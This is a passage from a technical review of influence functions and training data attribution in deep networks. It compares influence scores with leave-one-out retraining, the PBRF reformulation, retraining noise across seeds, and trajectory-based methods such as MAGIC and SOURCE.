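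Solver error cannot explain this decline, since the Hessian was exact. Replacing the exact inverse with the LiSSA recursion made the scores only slightly worse, though the gap between the two methods grew with depth. Basu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to curvature. As they added layers, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose, and the predicted size of the parameter change diverged further from the actual one. In a deeper network, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and improved the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

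Next they returned to a small convolutional network like Koh and Liang's. With weight decay, agreement over the 100 top-scoring training images was good overall, but the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.92 down to 0.38 depending on the test image. They also retrained without each of 100 images from around the 30th percentile of the scores, and there agreement dropped sharply. Part of that drop is expected because these images have nearly equal scores, so small errors are enough to reorder them. The order of unimportant examples also matters little to someone who reads only the top of the list. A worse failure would be an example with a low score but a large actual effect, because the explanation would omit it and an experiment that retrains only for the top-scoring examples could not detect the omission.

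For larger networks, Basu and colleagues tested each network on the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss, using the 40 top-scoring training images for each. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. LeNet is an early convolutional network with about 44,000 parameters here, and the VGG and ResNet networks are much deeper. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

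| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
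| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The values in the first column support the paper's title, falling from 0.87 for the small network to 0.22 for ResNet50. The CIFAR-10 columns are harder to reconcile with it. Both VGG networks and ResNet18 did better without weight decay, while LeNet fell from 0.69 to 0.09 without it. Basu and colleagues suggest that the networks have less excess capacity on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and that each architecture may need its own amount of weight decay (they used 0.001 throughout). They concede that the exact reasons are hard to establish.

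Chance may partly explain these differences, since each entry comes from a single test image and 40 training images. With so few pairs, an observed correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, so many of the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The contrast between the smallest and largest networks is too big to dismiss as chance, and it also appeared in a somewhat broader test. Across eight test images that spanned the range of losses, the Spearman correlation was 0.78 for the reduced MNIST set, but 0.11 for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with a hundred classes.

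### ImageNet

The largest experiment used a ResNet50 with 25.5 million parameters, trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Basu and colleagues chose two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster. They removed each of the 50 top-scoring training images in turn and retrained for two *epochs*, or passes through the data. Every correlation between the influence scores and the measured effects of removal was below 0.15.

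They then ran a control that casts doubt on the measurement, in which they trained the original model for two more epochs without removing any image. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 92.302% to 92.336%, but the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The drop must have been on the kit fox, whose loss started at 2.634, because the gila monster's started at only 0.081. Removing one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect that large.

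If all 50 retrained models drifted by the same amount, neither correlation would change, because the drift would add the same constant to every effect. Drift that differs between runs does distort the correlations, and Basu and colleagues observed high variability among their retrained results. We therefore cannot tell from the ImageNet figures whether the influence scores were wrong. Basu and colleagues conclude that at this scale one may need to remove groups of examples to get a reliable measurement.

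### Warm-start retraining as a yardstick

Koh and Liang, like Basu and colleagues, used *warm-start retraining*, which means they deleted an example and continued training from the already trained parameters. *Cold-start retraining* begins again from the original random initialization. It comes closer to showing what the model would have been like without the example, but takes far more computation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Basu and colleagues retrained for only 6% of the original training steps after each deletion.

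Continuing training briefly without the deleted example can replace retraining from scratch if the model has converged. The parameters are then at a minimum, the deletion shifts that minimum slightly, and a short run reaches the new one. If the model has not converged, the extra steps mix the effect of the deletion with the progress the model would have made anyway. Koh and Liang's network was still improving when they measured it. Basu and colleagues found that the two procedures gave similar parameters and correlations, but retraining from scratch took too much compute for them to repeat the comparison on their largest models.

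Influence scores can also disagree with retraining because the usual fixes to the Hessian change what the scores estimate. Sindlinger and colleagues credit this result to Bae and colleagues.

### The re-examination by Epifano and colleagues

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) suspected that the tests were flawed. They reran the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size, with and without weight decay, and with two other ways of stabilising training. They found that neither width nor depth significantly affected the Spearman correlation, and attributed the earlier finding to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

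On larger data the two studies agree. Epifano and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13, with ten repeats each. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and agreement fell steeply as the number of parameters grew. But Epifano and colleagues dispute the reason, objecting that nobody had shown warm-start retraining to be valid for large data sets. When they tracked the test loss during retraining, it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the model had left its original minimum. They also note that deleting one example changes the weights in the training loss by 1/n, about 0.0066 for Iris and 0.000016 for MNIST, so in a large data set there may be almost no effect to predict.

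Their Iris result is weaker evidence against Basu and colleagues than it looks, because they changed the experiment. They calculated the scores for the last layer alone and retrained only that layer. The last layer has five inputs and three outputs, so it has 18 parameters however deep the network is. Fitting it on fixed inputs is logistic regression, which is convex, so depth would probably matter little. They also selected the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, while Basu and colleagues selected by influence. The study also doesn't settle whether curvature is to blame, since they report in the text that the largest eigenvalue rose with network size but report no difference in a caption.

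Epifano and colleagues also criticise the Spearman correlation. They show two networks for which the absolute Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes is about 0.85. The changes match closely apart from their scale in the network trained on Iris, but deviate widely from each other in the one trained on MNIST. This is a good reason to plot the predicted changes against the actual ones before trusting the correlation.

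They conclude that the low correlations do not prove the explanations inaccurate. That is fair, but it gives little reason to trust influence functions. If the retraining test is invalid for large networks, failing it is not evidence against the scores, but there is still no successful test to support them.

### Averaging over training runs

Later work has dealt with the noise more directly. Suppose the true leave-one-out effects have a standard deviation of 1, and chance differences between training runs add noise with a standard deviation of 3. Even perfect scores would then have an expected correlation with the measured effects of only 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32. Averaging each effect over 100 runs reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.3 and raises the expected correlation to 0.96.

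Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this pattern in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out results was close to zero on individual runs, but it approached 0.9 as they averaged over more random seeds, up to hundreds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so this was a cold-start test. Low correlations from single retraining runs, like those of 2020, can therefore result from noise in the measurement. However, Mlodozeniec and colleagues made their predictions with *unrolled differentiation* rather than the standard formula. This method follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step instead of assuming that the model has reached a minimum. Their result shows that leave-one-out effects are predictable in a small network, but not that ordinary influence scores predict them.

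### Removing subsets instead of single examples

Few groups have the compute for hundreds of training runs per deletion, so most recent studies remove random subsets and use the linear datamodeling score. If the effects of deletions were additive and there were no noise, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects would be the same across random subsets of a fixed size as across all the individual training examples. In practice, the effects of removing related examples are not additive, so a good result for subsets does not guarantee a good ranking of single examples.

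*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) obtained by far the best agreement in such a test. It fixes the initialization and the order of the data, so that retraining on the same data gives exactly the same model, and then calculates the derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight through the whole training process. When random subsets of 1% of CIFAR-10 were removed from a ResNet-9's training data, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

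A first-order estimate can predict the results of retraining a deep network. The standard influence function fails largely because it replaces the training process with a calculation at an assumed minimum. Comparing MAGIC with earlier methods is somewhat unfair to them, because they predict the average over many training runs, while MAGIC predicts the result of one particular run.

The exact derivative also has limits. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over all 30,518 training steps of an 86-million-parameter model, the running derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step until 44.7% of the influence scores were no longer finite. Clipping the derivative kept the influence scores finite, but the datamodeling scores were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, close to chance. With 12 subsets per seed, this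 test could have missed a moderate correlation.

The method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues restarted a model with 152 million parameters from each of four saved stages, trained it for 100 more steps, and scored only the text used in those steps. The median datamodeling score was at least 0.86 at every stage and at least 0.99 at three of them. Gradient similarity scored near zero on the same subsets. In the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 when the stretch was extended to 400 steps, but the batch size also changed. Scores from a 100-step stretch can identify which of the latest training text affected a prediction, but they leave out everything the model had learned before the restart.

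## Which question the score answers

An influence score that disagrees with retraining can still accurately estimate something else. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that this is normally the case in neural networks. They split the mismatch between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three of these account for nearly all of it, and they arise because the two methods measure different things, not because of calculation errors. On this view, the scores accurately estimate the effect of downweighting an example while keeping the model close to its present predictions and parameters.

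### Five sources of mismatch

The *warm-start gap* is the difference between the results of cold-start and warm-start retraining. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. One training example has the loss ½(a − 1)² and the other has ½(b − 1)², so training ends at a = 1 and b = 1. Without the second example, the loss no longer depends on b, so cold-start retraining leaves b at 0, while warm-start retraining leaves it at 1, where the original training put it. The trained model fits the second example perfectly, so the example's gradient is zero, and so is its influence score for every prediction. That score agrees with warm-start retraining, even though b moved from 0 only because of this example. Deep networks also have many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches.

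The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the loss, where θˢ are the trained parameters. In the earlier two-parameter model, damping of 0.001 halved the predicted step in the flat direction and hardly changed the step in the steep direction. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect because gradient descent moves slowly in flat directions.

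The *non-convergence gap* arises when training stops before reaching a minimum. Further training without z then improves the fit to the other examples, whichever example z is. Bae and colleagues illustrate this with a partly trained classifier that separates two groups of points. When they delete a point in the corner and train further, the whole boundary shifts, whereas the influence estimate changes it only near the deleted point. The ImageNet control run by Basu and colleagues shows the same effect on a large scale. Bae and colleagues regard the extra training as a nuisance, and where it causes the mismatch, they consider influence scores arguably more useful than retraining.

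*Linearization error* comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line. It was the only error in the predicted shift in the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. *Solver error* is the inaccuracy left when a method such as LiSSA stops before reaching the exact solution.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues build the warm start, the damping and the unfinished training into one objective. Its minimum is the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. For the complete removal of z, it is the θ that minimises

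(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. Write yᵢ for the model's output on example i at θ, yᵢˢ for its output at θˢ, and ℓᵢ for the loss as a function of that output. Then Dᵢ is the *Bregman divergence*

Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(yᵢ) − ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ) · (yᵢ − yᵢˢ)

which is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at the old output. It is zero if the output has not changed. For a squared-error loss ½(yᵢ − tᵢ)² with label tᵢ, it reduces to ½(yᵢ − yᵢˢ)². The label has dropped out and the model's own earlier prediction has taken its place, so this term preserves the model's mistakes along with everything else it learned.

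The second term rewards a higher loss on z, which partly undoes the effect of training on z. The third term, the proximity penalty, keeps the parameters near θˢ.

Practical influence scores follow from this objective in one step. At θˢ the first and third terms are both at their minimum, even if the training loss is not. Their combined curvature there is exactly G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The second term has the gradient −g(z)/n. Setting the total gradient to zero gives

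Δ ≈ (1/n) (G + λI)⁻¹ g(z)

This is the original formula for the parameter change with the two usual fixes, the Gauss-Newton matrix and damping. Here those fixes give the correct curvature, although they are compromises when the goal is to estimate leave-one-out retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the resulting score as the exact influence on the PBRF. That is true for a tiny change in the weight of z, but removing z altogether introduces linearization error.

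### Testing the explanation

Bae and colleagues trained each network, picked 20 training examples at random and deleted them one at a time. The cold-start runs started from the original initialization, repeated the original data order, and then continued for half as many additional epochs. All the other runs started from the trained parameters and lasted half as long as the original training. The researchers computed the influence estimates using LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The models included logistic regression, fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a small language model.

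The next table gives the size of each part for some of them, measured as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. Sizes are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
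| Fully connected, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST (clothing images) | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, newspaper text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In the image networks, the gaps are much larger than the errors. The difference is less extreme for the Transformer, whose linearization error is about a sixth of its smallest gap. A tiny linearization error is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalties in the PBRF let the network change very little. Removing a single example may therefore produce little change for a linear approximation to get wrong.

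Correlations are a better test because they don't depend on how far the network's parameters move. Using a tenth of the MNIST training images, Bae and colleagues measured changes in test loss in three ways and compared them with the changes that influence functions predicted. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
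| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

For ResNet-20, the Pearson correlation is 0.09 with cold-start retraining, 0.02 with warm-start retraining and 0.81 with the PBRF. Across the five networks, the Spearman correlations range from 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF and from −0.51 to 0.58 with the two kinds of retraining. With only 20 deletions, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.44 in either direction, so the individual correlations with retraining mean little. An appendix also gives −0.10 instead of −0.55 for what appears to be the same fully connected network. The deleted examples were chosen at random, and most probably had tiny effects that differences between runs could easily hide. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the scores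 agree with the PBRF than that they disagree with the true effect of a deletion.

Bae and colleagues also tried a comparison that needs no special objective. They continued training the finished network both with and without z and took the difference, which cancels most of the effect of the extra training. On four data sets with small fully connected networks, influence scores had Pearson correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with these differences, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary warm-start retraining. Much of the apparent failure against warm-start retraining therefore came from the extra training.

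Basu and colleagues found that agreement with retraining fell as networks became deeper. Bae and colleagues varied a fully connected network from 1 to 15 layers and found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts. The first study measured a correlation and the second measured distances between outputs, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Both groups found that weight decay helps. Raising the damping reduced linearization and solver error but widened the proximity gap, so more damping can bring the score closer to the PBRF while taking the PBRF further from retraining.

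Later researchers have adopted the PBRF as a reference. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to define the effect of adding or deleting connections in a graph. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied the removal of random groups of training images, each 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, for a ResNet-9 and compared each group's summed scores with the PBRF. The sums ranked the groups accurately but estimated the sizes of the effects less accurately. Rescaling each group's estimated parameter change raised R², which penalises errors of scale, to a median of 0.965 over the test images.

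### How long the predicted effect lasts

When a real network continues training, no constraint keeps its predictions near the old ones. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined how long a predicted effect lasts in that case. They first prove that the formula does not need a convex loss. If the Hessian is invertible and the trained parameters are at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, the altered loss has a stationary point nearby, and the formula gives its approximate location. But training on the altered loss is not guaranteed to reach that point.

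They then bound how far two training runs can drift apart when their losses differ only by a small weight ε on some examples. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

C ε S (1 + e^(2AS))

where C limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and A limits how steeply the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. Influence functions assume that the distance stays proportional to ε. An exponential in S can break that assumption after enough steps, even if both runs use the same random choices. An upper bound doesn't show that the runs really do separate so fast, but Schioppa and colleagues observed exponential growth in both networks they tried.

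The researchers tested BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Starting from a saved stage of training, they downweighted each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training with the order of the data fixed, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. At each step they correlated the influence scores with the measured changes in loss, and they repeated the procedure nine times. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it peaked at about 0.3 and faded more slowly. Scores computed with conjugate gradients, which require positive curvature, had no predictive power at any point. Using a related solver without that requirement fixed the problem.

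Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only the effect of a limited amount of further training, and that they should not be tested against retraining from scratch. Their conclusion still applies to the ordinary score, which uses only one set of parameters, but not to all first-order estimates, since MAGIC later predicted the results of full retraining very accurately.

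A short-lived effect can be useful for correcting errors. Schioppa and colleagues took predictions that the model got wrong, changed the labels of the 50 training examples ranked most helpful to the correct answer, and trained on them for up to 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected far more errors than doing the same with random examples that carried the mistaken label. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average. These results are direct evidence for the local claim that the ranking identifies examples that can be used to change the model's prediction, though the evidence is much stronger for BERT than for the ResNet.

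### Objections to the PBRF as a standard

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, object that the PBRF uses a non-standard objective "tailored specifically to be closer to influence functions". If so, influence functions agree closely with the PBRF partly because it was designed that way. They propose ordinary further training as the standard instead, which means training the finished model further without an example, subtracting the effect of further training alone, and averaging the result over many random orders of the data. This refines the with-and-without comparison of Bae and colleagues.

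Influence functions did less well by this standard. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 orders and left out 50 or 100 training examples per data set, one at a time. Gradient similarity often matched the measured effects well early in training and less well later. For conjugate gradients and LiSSA, the match held steady or improved, but it was never as good as gradient similarity's best. All the methods did considerably worse on CIFAR-10 and film reviews than on tables of numbers. The steadiness seems to conflict with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues saw. Averaging may explain part of the difference, since agreement rose with the number of runs Wei and colleagues averaged.

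Showing that a score is the right answer to a different question is not enough to defend it, because almost any score is the right answer to some question. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show this for plain feature similarity, which compares the network's internal representations of two inputs and ignores the labels. They construct a one-step update of the model's last layer whose exact effect equals that similarity. That alone does not make feature similarity a reliable explanation of predictions, because the question must also be one that the person using the explanation wants answered.

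The choice of question matters even if every calculation is exact. Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to FashionMNIST, with a penalty that guarantees a single minimum, and computed several kinds of influence precisely. Training examples ranked differently by the effect of leaving them out than by the effect of giving them extra weight. The ranking by the effect of one gradient step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by the inverse Hessian. Two methods can therefore disagree even when both are accurate, and agreement with the PBRF does not by itself show that it is the right target. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead target the distribution of models over many training runs.

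### Must an explanation predict retraining?

The case against influence functions as explanations comes down to a short argument:

1. If a training example explains a prediction, the explanation should tell us what the model would have done without that example.
2. In deep networks, influence scores do not predict this.
3. So they are not reliable explanations of what deep networks predict.

The second premise is mostly sound for the standard score. Bae and colleagues accept it, and their correlations with retraining support it. Because the measurements are noisy, the true agreement may be better than the published figures, but nobody has shown that it is good in large networks.

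In reply to the first premise, they argue that the main uses of influence functions require only a local counterfactual about the trained model, not exact retraining. To test this on mislabelled data, they gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST images and ranked all the images by each image's effect on its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the ranking uncovered more than 80% of the wrong labels, whether the ranking came from the PBRF or from influence functions. Checking images at random would have found about 20%. Li and colleagues report a similar result for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels corrupted. They used LiSSA to rank the training images by how much each raised the loss on a trusted set, and 96% of the top 1% had wrong labels.

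This shows that the scores are useful for cleaning data, but it is weak support for using them as explanations. Mislabelled images tend to have large gradients, so a method can find them without predicting any counterfactual correctly. When Li and colleagues ranked the images by their effect on the model's raw output for the correct class, gradient similarity and LiSSA both reached 99.5% in the top 1%, so the curvature correction, which makes the score an estimate of the PBRF, added nothing in this test.

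A better reason to doubt the first premise is that retraining produces a different model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that attribution by retraining gives the same scores for every model that a training procedure might produce, so the scores are not specific to the model that made the prediction. Wei and colleagues distinguish an example's *contribution* to a model through training from the *sensitivity* of the finished model to that example. Someone who has downloaded a model without its training code can measure only sensitivity. Sensitivity is also more relevant for finding out which examples one could use to change this model's behaviour.

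The rejoinder is that someone who hears that a past case "caused" a prediction will think the model would have predicted something else if it had never seen that case. Specialists introduce the method this way too. Zhu and Cangelosi motivate it by asking how a prediction would change if an example were altered or removed, and Sindlinger and colleagues, four years after the PBRF paper, still describe influence functions as estimating the result of retraining without an example. Readers can hardly be expected to infer the narrower claim from these descriptions.

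In the model with parameters a and b, the value of b comes entirely from the second example, yet that example's influence score and its effect under the PBRF are both zero. Even a perfectly computed score would therefore mislead someone who wanted to know where the value of b came from. Real networks rarely fit an example so exactly that its gradient vanishes, and the ranking of examples can stay the same if all the gradients shrink together. But the PBRF takes the model's current predictions as given, including whatever the model learned from the example in question, and those predictions are often what the reader wants explained.

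The argument therefore gives good grounds for rejecting the claim "without this case, the model would have decided differently" when an influence score is the only evidence for it. It does not rule out a claim such as "if this model fitted this case slightly less closely and otherwise changed as little as possible, its loss on this input would rise." That second claim has fairly good support in small networks and much less in large ones, where few studies have measured even this local effect. Although their scores ranked groups accurately by the PBRF, Choi and colleagues warn against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples.

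## Stability across training runs

Training a deep network involves random choices, mainly the initial parameters and the order in which training examples are fed to the network in small batches. A number called the *seed* fixes these choices. An instance-level explanation is stable if retraining with the same data and procedure but a different seed gives much the same list of influential examples for the same input.

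If two training runs produce different lists of influential examples, both lists can be correct, because the prediction may really depend on different examples in the two models. Stability also doesn't guarantee that a list is correct. For example, an image's nearest neighbours in pixel space are the same for every seed because they don't depend on the model.

### The size of retraining noise

*Retraining noise* is the variation between models trained on the same data that differ only in their random seed. Suppose the loss on a test input varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing a certain training example raises the average loss by 0.002. With N runs that include the example and N that leave it out, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/N). For the effect to equal two standard errors, N must be 5,000.

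That makes 10,000 training runs for one example, and the measured difference would still have only a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors. Testing 1,000 examples this way would take about five million runs.

Using the same seeds with and without the example can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the losses of paired runs have a correlation of 0.99, most of the noise cancels and 50 pairs are enough. If deleting the example changes the course of training and the correlation drops to 0.5, it takes 2,500 pairs. The ImageNet retraining by Basu and colleagues used one short run per deletion, so it had little chance of detecting effects this small.

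### One run or the average over runs

The *average effect* of an example is the change in a prediction averaged over many seeds. The *single-run effect* is the change when the seed and data order stay fixed and only the example is missing. Ilyas and Engstrom show why the difference matters by splitting the error of any prediction about a retrained model:

expected squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

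A better attribution method can reduce the first term but not the second, because models trained on the same data can produce different outputs. If the seed and data order are fixed, this variance is zero and an exact prediction is possible in principle.

A deployed model comes from one training run, so someone who asks why it rejected a loan application needs to know a training example's effect in that run. The average effect across runs can mislead them. If an example raises the loss by 0.1 in half of all runs and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it affects the loss in every run. The spread between runs is still useful to the applicant, because it shows how much an example's effect depended on chance. The average is right for a developer deciding which data to drop before training a new model.

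### An early measurement

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the noise for every pair of training and test images in two small data sets in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. One data set had 150 training images of three handwritten digits and 900 test images. The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. For each deleted training image, they trained ten times with different random choices and saved the model at five late stages of each run, which gave 50 models with the image and 50 without. They then tested whether each pair's mean effect differed from zero. A high p-value means that noise could easily have produced the effect.

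The table gives the average p-values for a convolutional network with two layers.

| Data | What varied between runs | Leave-one-out effect | Influence score | Gradient similarity (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| Digits | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

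Varying the initial parameters caused more noise than varying the batch order, and larger models were noisier. When only the batch order varied, the average p-value of the leave-one-out effect on the digit data rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer. Nguyen and colleagues consider the cosine similarity overconfident because it varies much less across runs than the effect it is meant to estimate.

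These p-values are only a rough guide. If deletion had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so 0.692 suggests that the test overstates the noise. A likely reason is that runs with and without the example used the same starting points, but the test compared every run of one kind with every run of the other, so the shared variation did not cancel. The test also checks whether each effect differs from zero, not whether the same examples rank highest in every run.

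Pairs with low noise were rare but appeared in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for them. Finding them is hard without many retraining runs. The spread of the influence scores between models tracked the spread of the actual effects well, but the average scores did not correlate with the average effects. Comparing several trained models can therefore show which scores vary, but a steady score may still be wrong.

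### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the variation between runs as part of what attribution should predict. Training with a random seed draws one model from a distribution of possible models, so the output for a test input also has a distribution. *Distributional training data attribution* predicts how removing an example from the training set changes the mean, the variance or the whole distribution of outputs.

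The training examples that most affect a model's average prediction across runs can differ from those that most affect how much the prediction varies. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, but removing a different point changed the distribution of predictions most. Removing that second point shifted the average only modestly but made the prediction much more uncertain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also retrained small networks without random subsets of the data, and ranked the subsets by their effect on the mean and on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their members on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST, about as many as expected by chance. A list ranked by average effect can therefore omit the data that determine how much a prediction varies between runs.

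The same work gives a new derivation of influence functions that does not need a convex loss. Let rₜ be the predicted change in the parameters after t training steps if z had been missing from the start. Averaged over the random batches, and with learning rate η, it develops as

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + η (g(z)/n − H rₜ)

where the gradient and the Hessian are those at step t. The term g(z)/n is the push that z would have given the parameters in this step. The term H rₜ appears because the changed parameters have different gradients on the rest of the data, which partly pull them back. When training settles, r stops changing, so H r = g(z)/n and

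r = (1/n) H⁻¹ g(z)

This is the standard influence estimate for the minimum that the run reached. Applying the formula to models trained from many seeds gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the example z would produce.

The proof requires three conditions in place of convexity: the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, the run must approach a local minimum fast enough, and the gradient of z must have no component along flat directions at that minimum. If the last condition fails, r grows without limit. Even when all three hold, r can keep a component along the flat directions that depends on the path training took, and the formula ignores this component. On the concrete data, it hardly affected the predictions, and late in training the influence estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with estimates computed by following every training step. Training of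 large networks often stops well short of a minimum, so the theorem gives less support to their influence scores.

Influence functions also identified MNIST images whose removal would make a prediction vary less between runs, and retraining without those images did reduce the variation. But in a broader comparison on small networks, only unrolled differentiation, which follows every training step, predicted changes in variance well.

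### Following the training run

Unrolled differentiation is expensive because it needs curvature information at every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduce the cost with a method called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments, usually three, and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. Six saved stages of training are enough to estimate them. Along a direction with curvature μ, a segment of K steps multiplies the gradient of z by

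(1 − e^(−ηKμ)) / μ

In steep directions this expression is close to 1/μ, as in the exact inverse. In flat directions it approaches ηK, because K steps limit how far the parameters can move. Damping has nearly the same effect if λ = 1/(ηK). With a learning rate η of 0.1 and K = 100 steps, λ is 0.1. Damping can therefore represent the limited length of training, which gives a reason to choose a particular value. Each later segment of training multiplies the effect by e^(−ηKμ), so an example that appeared only early keeps its effect mainly in flat directions.

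SOURCE uses checkpoints from one training run, but it estimates influence averaged over batch orders from a fixed starting point. It takes six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC, or three times as much in a variant that averages the parameters within each segment of training. On models with up to 120 million parameters, it had higher linear datamodeling scores than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn when each method used a single training run. When each method averaged over ten runs, SOURCE still had the highest scores on every task except CIFAR-10.

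The advantage was especially clear for networks trained for only three passes through the data, or on two data sets in succession. But the correlations of all the methods dropped sharply when the test removed a single training example instead of a large subset. Retraining noise probably explains much of that drop.

MAGIC fixes the training run, so it predicts how one particular model would have changed if some of its training data had been removed. These predictions correlated almost perfectly with the results of retraining. The predicted losses also had the right scale, whereas those from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC became less accurate as the share of removed data rose from 1% to 20%.

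MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through every training step for each test example, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, that took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower, but their computation stays roughly constant as the number of test examples grows, while MAGIC's rises in proportion. Explaining 1,000 predictions with MAGIC would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. For a large language model, explaining even one prediction would take several times the computation of the original training.

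MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training routines are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary steps before the analysis begins is enough to fix this, but the scores then omit the effect of the data in those steps. A developer who wants such explanations has to plan for them before training and keep a record of the run. If a model has already been deployed without that record, the single-run effect may be impossible to compute.

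### Errors in trajectory methods

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined where methods that follow training go wrong. They removed an example from one training step, kept everything else about the run the same, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted one. This separates the method's errors from retraining noise, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the example from all of training.

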